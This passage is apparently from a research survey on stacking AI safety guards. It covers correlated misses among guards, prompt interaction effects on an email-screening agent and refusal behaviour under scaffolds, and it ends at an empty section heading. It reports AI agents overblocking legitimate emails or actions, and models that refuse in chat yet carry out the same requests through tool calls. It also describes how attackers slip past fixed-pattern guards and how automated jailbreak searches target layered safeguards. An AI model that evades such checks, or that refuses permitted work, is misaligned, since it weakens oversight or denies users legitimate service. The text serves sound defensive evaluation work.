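In Hu and colleagues' production traffic, a second filter stopped almost none of the harmful answers that got past the first. If two guards each miss 10% of harmful inputs, the bounds given earlier allow anywhere from 0% to 10% to get past both, depending on how much their misses overlap. Deployers who stack two such guards expect only 1% to get past both. The usual measure of overlap is the correlation between the guards' misses.

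### From correlation to joint miss rate

For each harmful input, let X₁ be 1 if the first guard misses it and 0 if the guard catches it, and define X₂ in the same way for the second guard. The averages of X₁ and X₂ are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product X₁X₂ is 1 only when both guards miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which makes the joint miss rate p₁p₂ plus the covariance. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations, σ₁ and σ₂, gives the correlation ρ, and a variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Therefore

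$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

When the correlation ρ between two guards' misses is zero, the probability that both miss the same harmful input is the product of their individual miss rates. For two guards that each miss 10% of harmful inputs, this joint miss rate is 1%. A correlation of 0.1 raises it to 1.9%, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 10%.

The same correlation makes the prediction wrong by a larger factor when the guards are good. If two guards each miss 1% of the time, multiplication predicts a joint miss rate of 0.01%, but a correlation of 0.1 raises the true rate to about 0.11%, eleven times the prediction.

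A low correlation can also hide a complete overlap when one guard is much better than the other. The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller miss rate, p₁, so the correlation cannot exceed

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

For guards that miss 1% and 50%, this ceiling is about 0.10. At that value, the weaker guard catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

Calculating the correlation ρ requires both guards' verdicts on the same labelled inputs, not just their published miss rates. Anyone with those verdicts can count the joint misses directly. The correlation is still useful for comparing pairs of guards with different miss rates, and for explaining why guards from different makers tend to miss the same inputs.

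### Why separately built guards fail together

An earlier example split harmful traffic into an easy half, where two guards caught everything, and a hard half. The misses overlap nearly as much if each guard independently misses 1% of the easy half and 19% of the hard half. Each guard still misses 10% overall, but both miss 1.81% (the average of 0.01% and 3.61%), rather than the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all harmful traffic. The correlation between their misses is only 0.09.

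The guards fail together because a miss by the first is evidence that the input is hard. Of the inputs it misses, 95% come from the hard half, and the second guard misses 18.1% of them instead of 10%. A third guard of the same kind would miss 19% of the inputs that both missed. All three would miss 0.34% of harmful inputs, over three times the 0.1% obtained by multiplying their individual miss rates, and this ratio grows with each further guard.

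The general argument comes from research on redundant software, in which several teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote on the answer. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine the whole population of programs that developers might write for a task. Let θ(x) be the share of these programs that would fail on input x. Two teams that work independently amount to two random draws from the population, so the probability that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

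$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the estimate from multiplication. The second is the variance of difficulty across inputs, which is never negative and is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee think equal difficulty is unlikely in most applications. The same argument applies to guards if θ(x) is the share of possible guards that would miss input x.

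To illustrate the size of the effect, Eckhardt and Lee assumed a population in which the average program fails once in 5,000 runs and no input defeats more than 10% of the programs. Five programs would bring the voting system below one failure in a billion runs if failures were independent, but with the assumed variation in difficulty it takes seventeen. They chose this distribution because it seemed reasonable, and they had no data from which to estimate a real one.

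The result applies to the average pair of programs. A particular pair might never fail on the same input, and the only way to find out is to test that pair.

Developers may also be able to make guards fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs that teams write by deliberately different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the two functions, which can be negative. Suppose the second guard in the example above missed 19% of the first half of the traffic and 1% of the second half, the reverse of the first guard. Both guards would then miss 1% × 19% of each half, or 0.19% overall, about a fifth of what multiplying their overall miss rates predicts.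 To get this benefit, a deployer needs a second guard that does well where the first does badly, and choosing one from a different maker doesn't guarantee that.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The best-known experiment on this question predates language models. In 1984, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to be accepted. The cases were different for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program.

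The experimenters then ran all the programs on one million random cases and compared the results with a reference program's. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on 0.97% of cases. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 cases. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight programs failed.

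When two programs fail at different rates, the correlation between their failures cannot reach 1. A program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and a program from California failed on all of those and 613 others. If their failures were independent, we would expect less than one joint failure. Their correlation of 0.59 looks moderate, but it is the highest possible for these failure rates. Another California program failed on 260 cases, and none of the nine Virginia programs failed on any of them.

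Some of the shared failures came from shared misunderstandings. For example, the task required deciding whether three points lie on a straight line, and more than one student checked only whether the angle at one of the points was zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared at both universities, so a particular teacher or course does not seem to have caused them.

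Supporters of redundant software criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. The original paper limits the finding to the one application and acknowledges that redundancy may still be worth having. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that three-program majority systems built from the experiment's 27 programs were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some were considerably less reliable than some single programs. So redundancy helped on average, but nobody could have calculated the size of the benefit from the individual failure rates.

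Testing two components for independence can take as much work as testing the system they form. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Guards miss far more often than such software fails, but the same difficulty arises once they are reasonably good. If two guards each miss 1% of harmful inputs and their misses are independent, both should miss the same input 0.01% of the time. By the 3/n rule given earlier, confirming a rate that low takes about 30,000 harmful test inputs with no joint misses.

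### A rule set and four language models

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap between guards that check an agent's actions, such as a command that would delete a database, before the agent carries them out. Of the 1,119 labeled actions, the correct verdict was to block 560 and allow 379. Yang left the other 180 out of the error rates because they called only for a warning.

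One of the five guards is a set of 174 fixed text patterns from AgentTrust, Yang's own software for checking agents. The other four are language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Yang calls these models judges, but they do the job of guards.

The rule set missed 13.4% of the 560 actions and Opus missed 10.5%. Multiplication predicts that both would miss 1.4%, and in fact both missed 1.3%, or seven actions. Haiku also missed 10.5%. For Haiku and Opus together, multiplication predicts 1.1%, or about six actions, but they jointly missed 29, which is 5.2%. Solving the formula above for the correlation between these two gives

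$$\rho = \frac{0.052 - 0.105^2}{0.105 \times 0.895} \approx 0.43$$

Difficulty alone could cause this overlap only if it varied a great deal from action to action. For example, each guard might miss half of the hardest actions, which make up about a fifth of the total, and none of the rest.

Yang also expresses the overlap as a number of multiplication-equivalent layers, which is the number of independent guards that would produce the same joint miss rate. Let g be the geometric mean of the guards' miss rates. A stack of n independent guards that each missed a share g would have a joint miss rate of gⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed rate and solving for n gives

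$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g}$$

Two independent guards score 2. Haiku and Opus together score about 1.3 (ln 0.052 / ln 0.105), so the second guard added about a third as much as an independent one would have. The rule set and Opus together score about 2.1.

The table gives the number of actions, out of 560, that every guard in a stack missed. A guard could also escalate an action to a human reviewer. Escalations count as catches in one of the two middle columns, and as misses in the other and in the last column.

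| Stack | Missed by all (escalation is a catch) | Missed by all (escalation is a miss) | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku + Opus | 29 | 35 | 1.32 |
| Opus + Sonnet | 49 | 53 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5 + Haiku | 6 | 31 | 1.34 |
| All four models | 5 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules + GPT-5.5 | 2 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rules + Haiku | 9 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules + Sonnet | 10 | 14 | 2.03 |
| Rules + Opus | 7 | 7 | 2.09 |
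| Rules + all four models | 2 | 2 | 2.77 |

When escalations count as misses, the rule set with any single model missed fewer actions than all four models together. If the four models missed actions independently, multiplying their miss rates would give the rate at which all four miss the same action, about 0.03%, or less than one action in 560. All four actually missed 19 actions (3.4%), over a hundred times as many.

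Choosing models from different companies helped very little. Pairs of Claude models scored between 1.22 and 1.32 equivalent layers, and pairs of GPT-5.5 with a Claude model scored between 1.34 and 1.44. Yang later ran a DeepSeek model on two of the three sets of actions, and its pairs with the other four models scored between 1.26 and 1.34. Knight and Leveson found the same with two universities, and the difficulty argument predicts this result if the same actions are hard for all the models.

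The good result for the rule set is less certain because it depends on only seven joint misses out of 560. That count is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 2.6%, and the upper end is nearly twice the rate expected from multiplying the separate miss rates. The data also did not meet the standard Yang had set in advance for calling the rule set and the models independent. The study therefore did not rule out excess overlap between them, although it detected none.

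### What one more guard adds

A guard's miss rate poorly predicted how many actions it would catch that the rest of the stack missed. With escalations counted as misses, the rule set missed 13.9% of the actions, and the four models missed 13.3% on average. For each set of three models, Yang found the actions that all three missed and counted how many an extra guard would catch. The rule set caught 17 to 28, depending on the three models, and the fourth model caught 0 to 13.

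Yang also added a pack of rules for cloud services to the rule set, which reduced its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the pack caught none of the actions that any set of three models had missed, because nearly all the additional actions it caught were ones that all four models already blocked. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise the better score even though the pack would give a deployer with three of these models no extra protection. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of the actions on its own still caught two or three that the models had missed.

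Yang acknowledges that one pack does not show that extra rules are always redundant, but in this measured case the guard's score improved and the leak rate did not change.

Maximizing the number of equivalent layers would also be a mistake, because it can fall even when a pair of guards misses no more than before. On the cloud-related actions, the pack lowered it for every pair of the rule set and a model, from a range of 1.75 to 2.05 to a range of 1.56 to 1.88, although the pairs' joint misses stayed the same. The rule set had improved on its own, so multiplying the miss rates now predicted fewer joint misses, and the pairs did worse relative to that prediction. A guard can also be independent of its partner and still contribute little. If it misses half of all harmful inputs, it can only halve the number that get through.

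Overlap has the opposite effect on false alarms. On 246 harmless actions, the rule set and the DeepSeek model each raised 17 false alarms, six of them on the same actions. Together they would wrongly stop 28 actions, compared with 34 if there were no overlap. This pair showed no significant correlation in its misses, so a deployer should probably measure overlap in misses and overlap in false alarms separately, although six shared errors are too few to support much of a conclusion.

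### Escalations and substituted models

GPT-5.5 escalated 47 of the 560 actions to a human. Its miss rate is 1.4% if escalations count as catches, by far the lowest of the five guards, and 9.8% if they count as misses. The same-failure premise applies here within a single study. The right figure depends on what happens after escalation, and Yang had no human reviewers to test. If reviewers stopped half of the escalated actions, the miss rate would be 5.6%.

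Yang reports that the choice reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the guard that escalated most. "Reversed" is a little strong for some of them. In one, an apparent advantage for pairs from different companies shrank by about half, and in another, a comparison that was significant in 6 of 12 cases became significant in all 12. But the effect on the full stack is large. The four models together miss five actions under one count and 19 under the other, so the choice of count determines whether they do better or worse than the rule set paired with Opus alone. Yang recommends publishing results under both counts whenever a guard can escalate.

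The other measurement problem was that one guard was not always the model Yang had requested. Yang sent the actions to Opus 5 in 112 batches, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the change was the field in each call's record that names the model. Without that field, Yang would have reported all the verdicts as Opus 5's. The earlier review found that outsiders can't use the public documents of model developers and hosting companies to rule out this kind of substitution.

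The older model also judged a non-random sample of the actions. It judged 79% of the actions that should be blocked in one of the three sets but only 32% in another, so comparing Opus across the sets partly compares two models. Yang had planned to keep only the batches from whichever version answered most often. That would have left 279 of the 560 actions, so Yang kept them all and also reported the two versions separately. Neither version's misses were noticeably correlated with the rule set's.

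Yang then repeated the experiment with the three Claude versions fixed. The pattern of overlap was nearly the same, at 1.20 to 1.37 equivalent layers for two models and 1.88 to 2.18 for the rule set with a model. The individual scores were much less stable. Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions, compared with 6 in an earlier run recorded under the same version. The wording of the instructions and the way the actions were delivered had changed between the two runs. A deployer could therefore probably reuse the study's findings on how the guards' misses overlap more safely than any guard's own miss rate.

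### Where the separation weakens

Yang's own project supplied all three sets of actions, and two of them favour the rule set. Its developers tuned the rules on one and patched them after testing on the other. The patches mattered little, since undoing them changes the verdict on only one of the 344 actions that should be blocked in that second set. The tuning may matter more, since no action in the tuning set got past both the rule set and a model.

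The third set, which covers cloud services and was not used for tuning, has 87 actions to block, and the rule set missed 53% of them. Pairs of the rule set and a model scored between 1.75 and 2.05 equivalent layers, and pairs of models scored between 1.26 and 1.62. The two ranges are separate, as before, but the lowest possible score is not always 1. With complete overlap, the joint miss rate equals the smaller of the two miss rates, so the lowest possible score is ln(min p) / ln g. This floor is high when one guard misses half of the actions and the other misses few, and it was between 1.54 and 1.73 for the pairs with the rule set. When each score is measured from its floor, the two kinds of pair cannot be told apart with 87 actions.

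Combining the three sets also makes the rule set's misses look less correlated with the models' misses. Its correlation with each model is close to zero over all 560 actions, but in the second set, the largest, all four correlations are slightly positive, at 0.06 to 0.16 when escalations count as catches. The rule set did worst on the cloud actions, where each of the Claude models missed at most four, and this difference between the sets lowers the overall correlation. The remaining association was not significant in a test that allowed for the differences between the sets. Still, the overall figure may not apply to an agent that performs only one kind of action.

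The only evidence from another team's data is weaker. Yang ran the rule set and three Claude models on 558 risky command-line snippets from a public benchmark. Every guard missed most of the snippets, with the rule set missing 431 and the models between 336 and 407. On a scale from complete overlap in misses to independence, the rule set and a model were a little less than halfway along, while two models were at most a fifth of the way. As before, the rule set and a model were closer to independence than two models were.

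It is unclear why the models' misses overlap. Yang estimated how much of the overlap comes from some actions being hard for any guard, scoring each action's difficulty by how many of the other guards missed it. The estimates ranged from 31.8% to 61.8%, depending on which guards supplied the difficulty score and how escalations were counted. The rest might come from a weakness the models share, or only from the crudeness of a difficulty score based on two or three guards. Actions containing disguised commands, one plausible shared weakness, got past two models at once less often than other actions of similar difficulty.

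The study's test actions were also written in advance, and nobody revised them to get past the guards after seeing the verdicts. Fixed patterns are especially vulnerable to such revision, because an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Against that attacker, the stack would miss as many actions as its models would miss without the rules.

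## Interaction effects between prompts, guards and models

Yang could run the guards separately and then count the misses they shared, because no guard's verdict affected another's. Instructions in a prompt are harder to separate. They all go to the same base model, so a new instruction can change how the model responds to the old ones, just as retrieved documents can change how it responds to a harmful question. The non-interference premise is that this does not happen, and testing it requires experiments that change two things at once.

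The smallest such experiment has four configurations: neither change, each change alone, and both together. Write y₀₀ for the score with neither change, y₁₀ and y₀₁ for the scores with only the first or only the second, and y₁₁ for the score with both. The first change then has two effects, y₁₀ − y₀₀ without the second change and y₁₁ − y₀₁ with it. The average of the two is its main effect. The difference between them is the interaction effect:

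$$I = (y_{11} - y_{01}) - (y_{10} - y_{00}) = y_{11} - (y_{10} + y_{01} - y_{00})$$

The last bracket is the forecast a deployer would get by testing each change alone and adding the effects, so the interaction is the error in that forecast.

### Two prompts for an email agent

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, ran this experiment on an agent that reads incoming email. The agent either proceeds with the links in each message or blocks them, without human review. Recall is the share of phishing emails the agent blocks. The system prompt describes the agent's role and priorities, and the user prompt gives the task along with each email. Each prompt had a neutral version and a security-minded version.

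| Recall | Both prompts neutral | Only user prompt security-minded | Only system prompt security-minded | Both security-minded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.8% | 67.4% | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1% | 71.1% | 97.8% | 93.1% |

On Gemini 3 Flash, the security-minded system prompt raised recall by 45.7 points when the user prompt was neutral and by 18.3 points when it was security-minded. Its main effect is the average, 32.0 points, and the interaction is

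$$I = 18.3 - 45.7 = -27.4 \text{ points}$$

The user prompt raised recall by 14.6 points under the neutral system prompt but lowered it by 12.8 points under the security-minded one, so its main effect, the average of the two, was only 0.9 points. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the interaction was −30.7 points, and the user prompt again raised recall under one system prompt and lowered it under the other.

In a two-by-two experiment, a change's effect is its main effect plus half the interaction in one setting and minus half the interaction in the other. The main effect therefore gives the right direction in both settings only if it is larger than half the interaction. For the user prompt on Gemini 3 Flash, the main effect is 0.9 percentage points and half the interaction is 13.7, so the prompt raises recall by 14.6 points in one setting and lowers it by 12.8 in the other. A deployer who adopted both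 security-minded prompts because both had positive main effects would get 85.7% recall instead of 98.5%.

### Whether the scale creates the interaction

Adding the separate effects on Gemini 3 Flash gives a forecast of 52.8 + 14.6 + 45.7 = 113.1% recall, which is impossible. The security-minded system prompt alone raised recall to 98.5%, so the user prompt, which added 14.6 points on its own, could add at most 1.5 more. Some of the −27.4-point interaction therefore arises because recall cannot exceed 100%.

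Odds avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. The odds of blocking a phishing email are the share blocked divided by the share missed. They were 1.12 with both prompts neutral, 2.07 with only the user prompt changed and 65.7 with only the system prompt changed. The first change multiplied the odds by 1.85 and the second by 58.7. If the effects combined without interaction on this scale, the odds with both changes would be

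$$1.12 \times 1.85 \times 58.7 \approx 121$$

The predicted odds correspond to a recall of 99.2%. The actual odds were about 6, roughly a twentieth of the prediction. Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so the interaction is still strongly negative on the log-odds scale. Scaling the miss rates, as earlier sections did for guards, predicts the result no better. The user prompt alone reduced misses to 69% of their former level, so it should have reduced the remaining 1.5% to about 1.0%, but misses rose to 14.3%.

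The interaction would remain on any other scale that preserves the order of recall values, because the user prompt's effect changes direction. Without that reversal, a change of scale can make an interaction disappear. For example, if recall with both prompts had been 99%, the interaction would have been −14.1 percentage points but almost zero in log-odds.

The table covers recall only, so the combination might also have blocked fewer legitimate emails. In Litvak's main comparison, 11 models given the most cautious of six general prompts blocked about 93% of phishing emails but also 57% of legitimate ones. Higher recall may therefore partly reflect a greater tendency to block any email. The experiment also used models from a single family, and the reversal might not occur with other wordings.

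### The same facts in different interfaces

A template also determines what kind of response the model gives. Some safety tests have a model judge whether an action is safe, and people may take the result as evidence of what the model would do as an agent. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this inference with 300 pairs of situations. The situations in each pair have the same task, history and proposed action, but differ in one fact that makes the action safe or unsafe. For example, a rule may permit sending data to a certain recipient in one situation but not in the other.

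Their measure is sensitivity, the difference that this fact makes to the response:

$$\text{sensitivity} = P(\text{takes the action} \mid \text{safe}) - P(\text{takes the action} \mid \text{unsafe})$$

A model that always takes the proposed action scores 0 points, and one that takes it exactly when it is safe scores 100. When the model only gives a verdict, its score is how much more often it outputs "block" in the unsafe situation than in the safe one.

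All six models were less sensitive when choosing a next action than when judging one. Qwen3.8-27B's sensitivity fell from 73.2 points to 42.0, and GLM-4.7-Flash's from 58.8 to 1.7. GLM blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions as a judge but took 98.3% of them as an agent. Ranking the models by their sensitivity as judges would have identified the two most sensitive agents, Qwen and MiniMax-M3, in the right order, but GLM ranked third as a judge and last as an agent.

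Chen and colleagues ran a two-by-two experiment on the agent's first response to see which features of the interface mattered. One change added a checkpoint instruction, which said that the response was only a decision and that no tool would run. The other removed the model's option to choose a different action, so it could choose only the proposed action or stopping. The forecast column shows the sum of the two changes' separate effects.

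| Model | Neither | Checkpoint only | Two options only | Both, forecast | Both, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 42.2 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 56.2 | 68.3 |
| Mistral | 38.2 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 16.8 | 44.8 |
| Gemma | 18.0 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 9.2 | 28.1 |
| GLM | 3.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 22.7 | 36.1 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 65.2 | 41.1 |
| MiniMax | 40.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 32.4 | 48.6 |

The interactions range from −24.1 points for DeepSeek to +28.0 for Mistral, and none of the six 95% intervals includes zero. The forecast is too high for DeepSeek and too low for the other five models. A deployer who raised the forecast for DeepSeek based on results from any of the other five would make it less accurate.

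The main effect of the checkpoint instruction was positive in every model, between 8.4 and 29.3 points, and Chen and colleagues describe it as the only consistent effect. But it was consistent only on average. With the instruction, Mistral gained 24.9 points when it had two options and lost 3.1 when it could choose freely, while DeepSeek lost 1.0 with two options and gained 23.1 with free choice.

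Limiting the models' options changed their behaviour, even though they chose an alternative action only 111 times across 43,200 responses. The wording that imposed the limit may therefore have affected their behaviour more than the limit itself.

The checkpoint instruction combined several cues, so the experiment does not show which cue had the effect. A model may also act more or less cautiously when its input indicates that nothing will run. The test materials seem mostly sound, since two annotators each passed 105 of 120 sampled pairs on all five criteria.

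### A template validated on one model

Deployers often keep a system prompt when they replace the model. Litvak's main comparison tested ten system prompts on 11 models. With one prompt, from a set developed on the two Gemini models, Grok 4.1 Fast had a recall of 96.7% and blocked 5.0% of legitimate emails. With the same prompt, DeepSeek v3.2 had a recall of 99.8% but blocked 89.7% of legitimate emails. A deployer who switched from Grok to DeepSeek and checked only recall would have seen an improvement and missed the rise in blocked legitimate emails.

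Litvak also reports that narrow instructions can harm models that already detect phishing well. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught an average of 94.6% of phishing emails with the six general prompts, but only 75.4% with one narrow prompt. However, with the general prompts it also blocked 81.2% of legitimate emails. With its best tuned prompt, it caught 90.9% of phishing emails and blocked only 7.1% of legitimate ones, which most deployers would consider a large improvement. Litvak measured the low false-positive rates on synthetic emails and found much higher rates on a more varied set of legitimate mail.

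Different models can have similar safety scores with the same prompt template even when the template changes their scores by very different amounts. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) reports that framing 320 test prompts with an EU directive on violence against women raised refusals from 0% to 100% for Mistral Small and from 96.6% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the framing, all six models had refusal rates between 99.7% and 100%, so a test on any one of them would have predicted the others' rates almost perfectly. These results don't show whether the added text would also make the models refuse harmless questions.

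These results suggest that a template tested on one model is a sensible first candidate for another, but it needs retesting on the second model with both harmless and harmful inputs. The same applies when a supplier replaces a model with a newer version.

### Tools, scaffolds and refusals

Turning a chat model into an agent changes several things at once, and some affect refusals much more than others. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) tests these changes separately on a set of harmful agent tasks. Describing the model as an agent changed refusals by about 2 points for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and both intervals included zero. Refusals fell when the models also had tools, and fell further when they had to respond with a tool call.

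A model can also refuse a request in chat but still act on it through tool calls. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares five models' chat answers with their tool calls on 2,304 prompts. In the worst cases, the model acted on 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

However, fewer refusals do not always mean more harm, so scoring a harness by refusals can overstate the loss of safety. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, putting GPT-6-Luna inside a harness called DrugAgent reduced explicit refusals of harmful chemistry requests from 46.0% to 8.7%, but the rate of harmful answers was 2.7% without the harness and 1.3% with it.

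### A guard that scores better when its predictions are reversed

Some guards interact with the model by sending it feedback. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied guards that use a second model, or a second copy of the same one, to predict the outcome of an agent's proposed action. If the predicted outcome is bad enough, the guard blocks the action and returns an explanation, and the agent proposes something else. They compared an agent guarded this way with one that had no predictions and one that could request them as advice.

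Four models were tested on digital office tasks and simulated household tasks. For the office tasks, the safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when the agent breaks rules about tools, resources or information. A separate score from 0 to 100 measures task completion and gives partial credit.

The blocking guard's effect depends on the model and the task, so its supplier could not describe it with one number. On the office tasks, the guard raised the safety score of all four models by 2.7 to 10.1 points. Completion barely changed for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell by 8.4 points for GLM-5.3-Flash. On the household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose by 12.6 points for Gemini and fell by up to 7.1 points for the other three models. Each office task also used about six times as many tokens with the guard.

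Zhao and colleagues then altered the guard's predictions. In the most extreme condition, they reversed the predictions, so the guard tended to block actions it had predicted to be safe and allow those it had predicted to be unsafe. Each cell below gives the safety score, then the completion score.

| Model | No guard | Normal guard | Reversed guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 85.1 / 82.4 | 90.1 / 13.7 |
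| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 87.4 / 19.8 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 72.2 / 88.2 | 100.0 / 4.7 |

The reversed guard had the highest safety score for all three models, probably because most proposed actions are harmless. A guard that blocks harmless actions therefore stops nearly everything, and an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. This raises the safety score in the same way that blocking every request raises a guard's recall.

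The researchers also replaced the explanation the agent read with irrelevant text, while the guard still blocked actions based on its original risk judgment. With Qwen, the safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. Because the risk judgment was unchanged, the higher safety score doesn't show that the guard works equally well without meaningful predictions. The large fall in completion suggests that the real explanations had helped the agent find permitted ways to finish its tasks.

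The gain of 3.5 points is also too small to mean much. Qwen without a guard scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 in three sets of runs, so differences of 2 points can arise with no change to the guard. Irrelevant text also raised GLM's safety score, but it lowered Gemini's.

A higher system safety score after adding a guard has at least two possible explanations. The guard may be identifying unsafe actions, or it may be blocking so many actions that it stops some unsafe ones by chance. Comparing it with a guard that blocks the same share of actions at random can help separate these explanations. If the real guard does no better, its predictions add nothing to safety. A comparison with an unguarded pipeline alone cannot separate them, although a sharp fall in task completion may be a sign of overblocking.

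### When main effects are enough

A change can have such a large effect that interactions hardly matter in deciding whether to adopt it. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) describes a scaffold that makes an agent reason about safety before acting and lets it refuse as one of its actions. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to over 90% for both GPT-4o and GPT-5, while completion of harmless tasks stayed at 93% and 99%. A deployer choosing between this scaffold and none would probably make the same choice with either model.

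Other changes seem to have little effect on average. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same questions on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and unnecessary refusals, first directly and then through three scaffolds. One scaffold let the model reason and use simple tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise its answer. Each of these lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. The third, map-reduce, which split the question into parts and combined the answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points.

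The choice of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. The scaffold figure understates the effect of scaffolds, although it is the strongest evidence here that a deployer can ignore them. Each outcome is either safe or unsafe, so most of the variation is between individual questions, and a fall of 7.3 points in one of four configurations accounts for only about half a percent of the total.

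Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so the average change for the two models is a gain of 1 point. Part of the change probably comes from the measurement, because map-reduce usually removed the multiple-choice options when it split a question into parts. In a separate test, Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed scores by roughly 5 to 20 points on three of the five benchmarks.

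The best case for main effects comes from system prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of detail. They separated a model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, d′, from its reluctance to refuse, c. If H is the share of harmful requests refused, F the share of harmless requests refused, and z the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, then

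$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The average c was 0.302 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the first kind in all 13 models. At these averages, a model with a typical d′ of 2.37 would refuse about 81% of harmful and 7% of harmless requests with the first kind of prompt, and 74% and 4% with the second. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d′. More detailed instructions made models refuse more, but did not reliably improve their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A deployer can therefore often predict whether such a prompt will increase or decrease refusals on a new model.

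The size of a prompt's effect is harder to predict. Gupta and Tanwisuth's statistical model contains only main effects, so any interactions end up in the unexplained remainder. Their published test statistics imply that differences between language models account for about 91% of the variation in c, the main effects of the prompts for 3.5%, and the remainder for 5.6%. Some of the remainder is noise, particularly as three of the language models answered only about 30 requests per condition. Main effects are a good guide to which models refuse most, but once a deployer has chosen a model, they explain only about two-fifths of the variation in c from prompt to prompt.

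## Assembled safeguard stacks compared with estimates from their parts

The experiments so far changed one or two components at a time, but a deployer may put six or seven safeguards around one model. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a stack of that size in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* They measured each safeguard alone, estimated the whole stack's performance from those results, and then attacked the assembled stack to check the estimate.

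The main base model was Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 that is fairly easy to jailbreak. Five of the seven safeguards can block a request: a filter for text to which the model assigns low probability, a check for unusual tokens, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, and two probes that read Vicuna's activations at different depths. The other two change how Vicuna responds. A system prompt encourages refusals, and an aggregator runs Vicuna on four slightly garbled copies of the prompt and returns an answer or a refusal, whichever is more common.

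Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each safeguard on 100 harmful behaviours. A behaviour is something a user might ask the model to do, however the request is worded. For each behaviour, an automated search that took the safeguard into account looked for a prompt that would produce a harmful answer. They ran each search three times, for a total of 300 attempts per safeguard.

### Three kinds of joint failure

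Suppose the behaviour is writing a threatening letter to a witness, and the stack consists of the improbable-text filter and the guard model. One attacker faces only the filter and finds a prompt that works. Another faces only the guard model and finds a different prompt that works. The same behaviour has got past both safeguards, but in separate attacks.

This doesn't mean that any single prompt gets past both, because the filter and the guard model might each block the prompt that beat the other. The earlier formula for the joint miss rate describes failures on the same input, so plugging in a correlation measured in separate attacks won't predict how often one prompt beats both.

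A deployer mostly wants to know whether an attacker who faces the whole stack can find a prompt that works. Even if the two existing prompts fail against the stack, the attacker may still find another that succeeds. Success in the separate attacks doesn't show that such a prompt exists, since there may be no prompt that beats both safeguards at once. If one safeguard rewrites the prompt or adds instructions, the rest of the stack may also behave differently than it did in the separate tests.

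### Leaks from the assembled stacks

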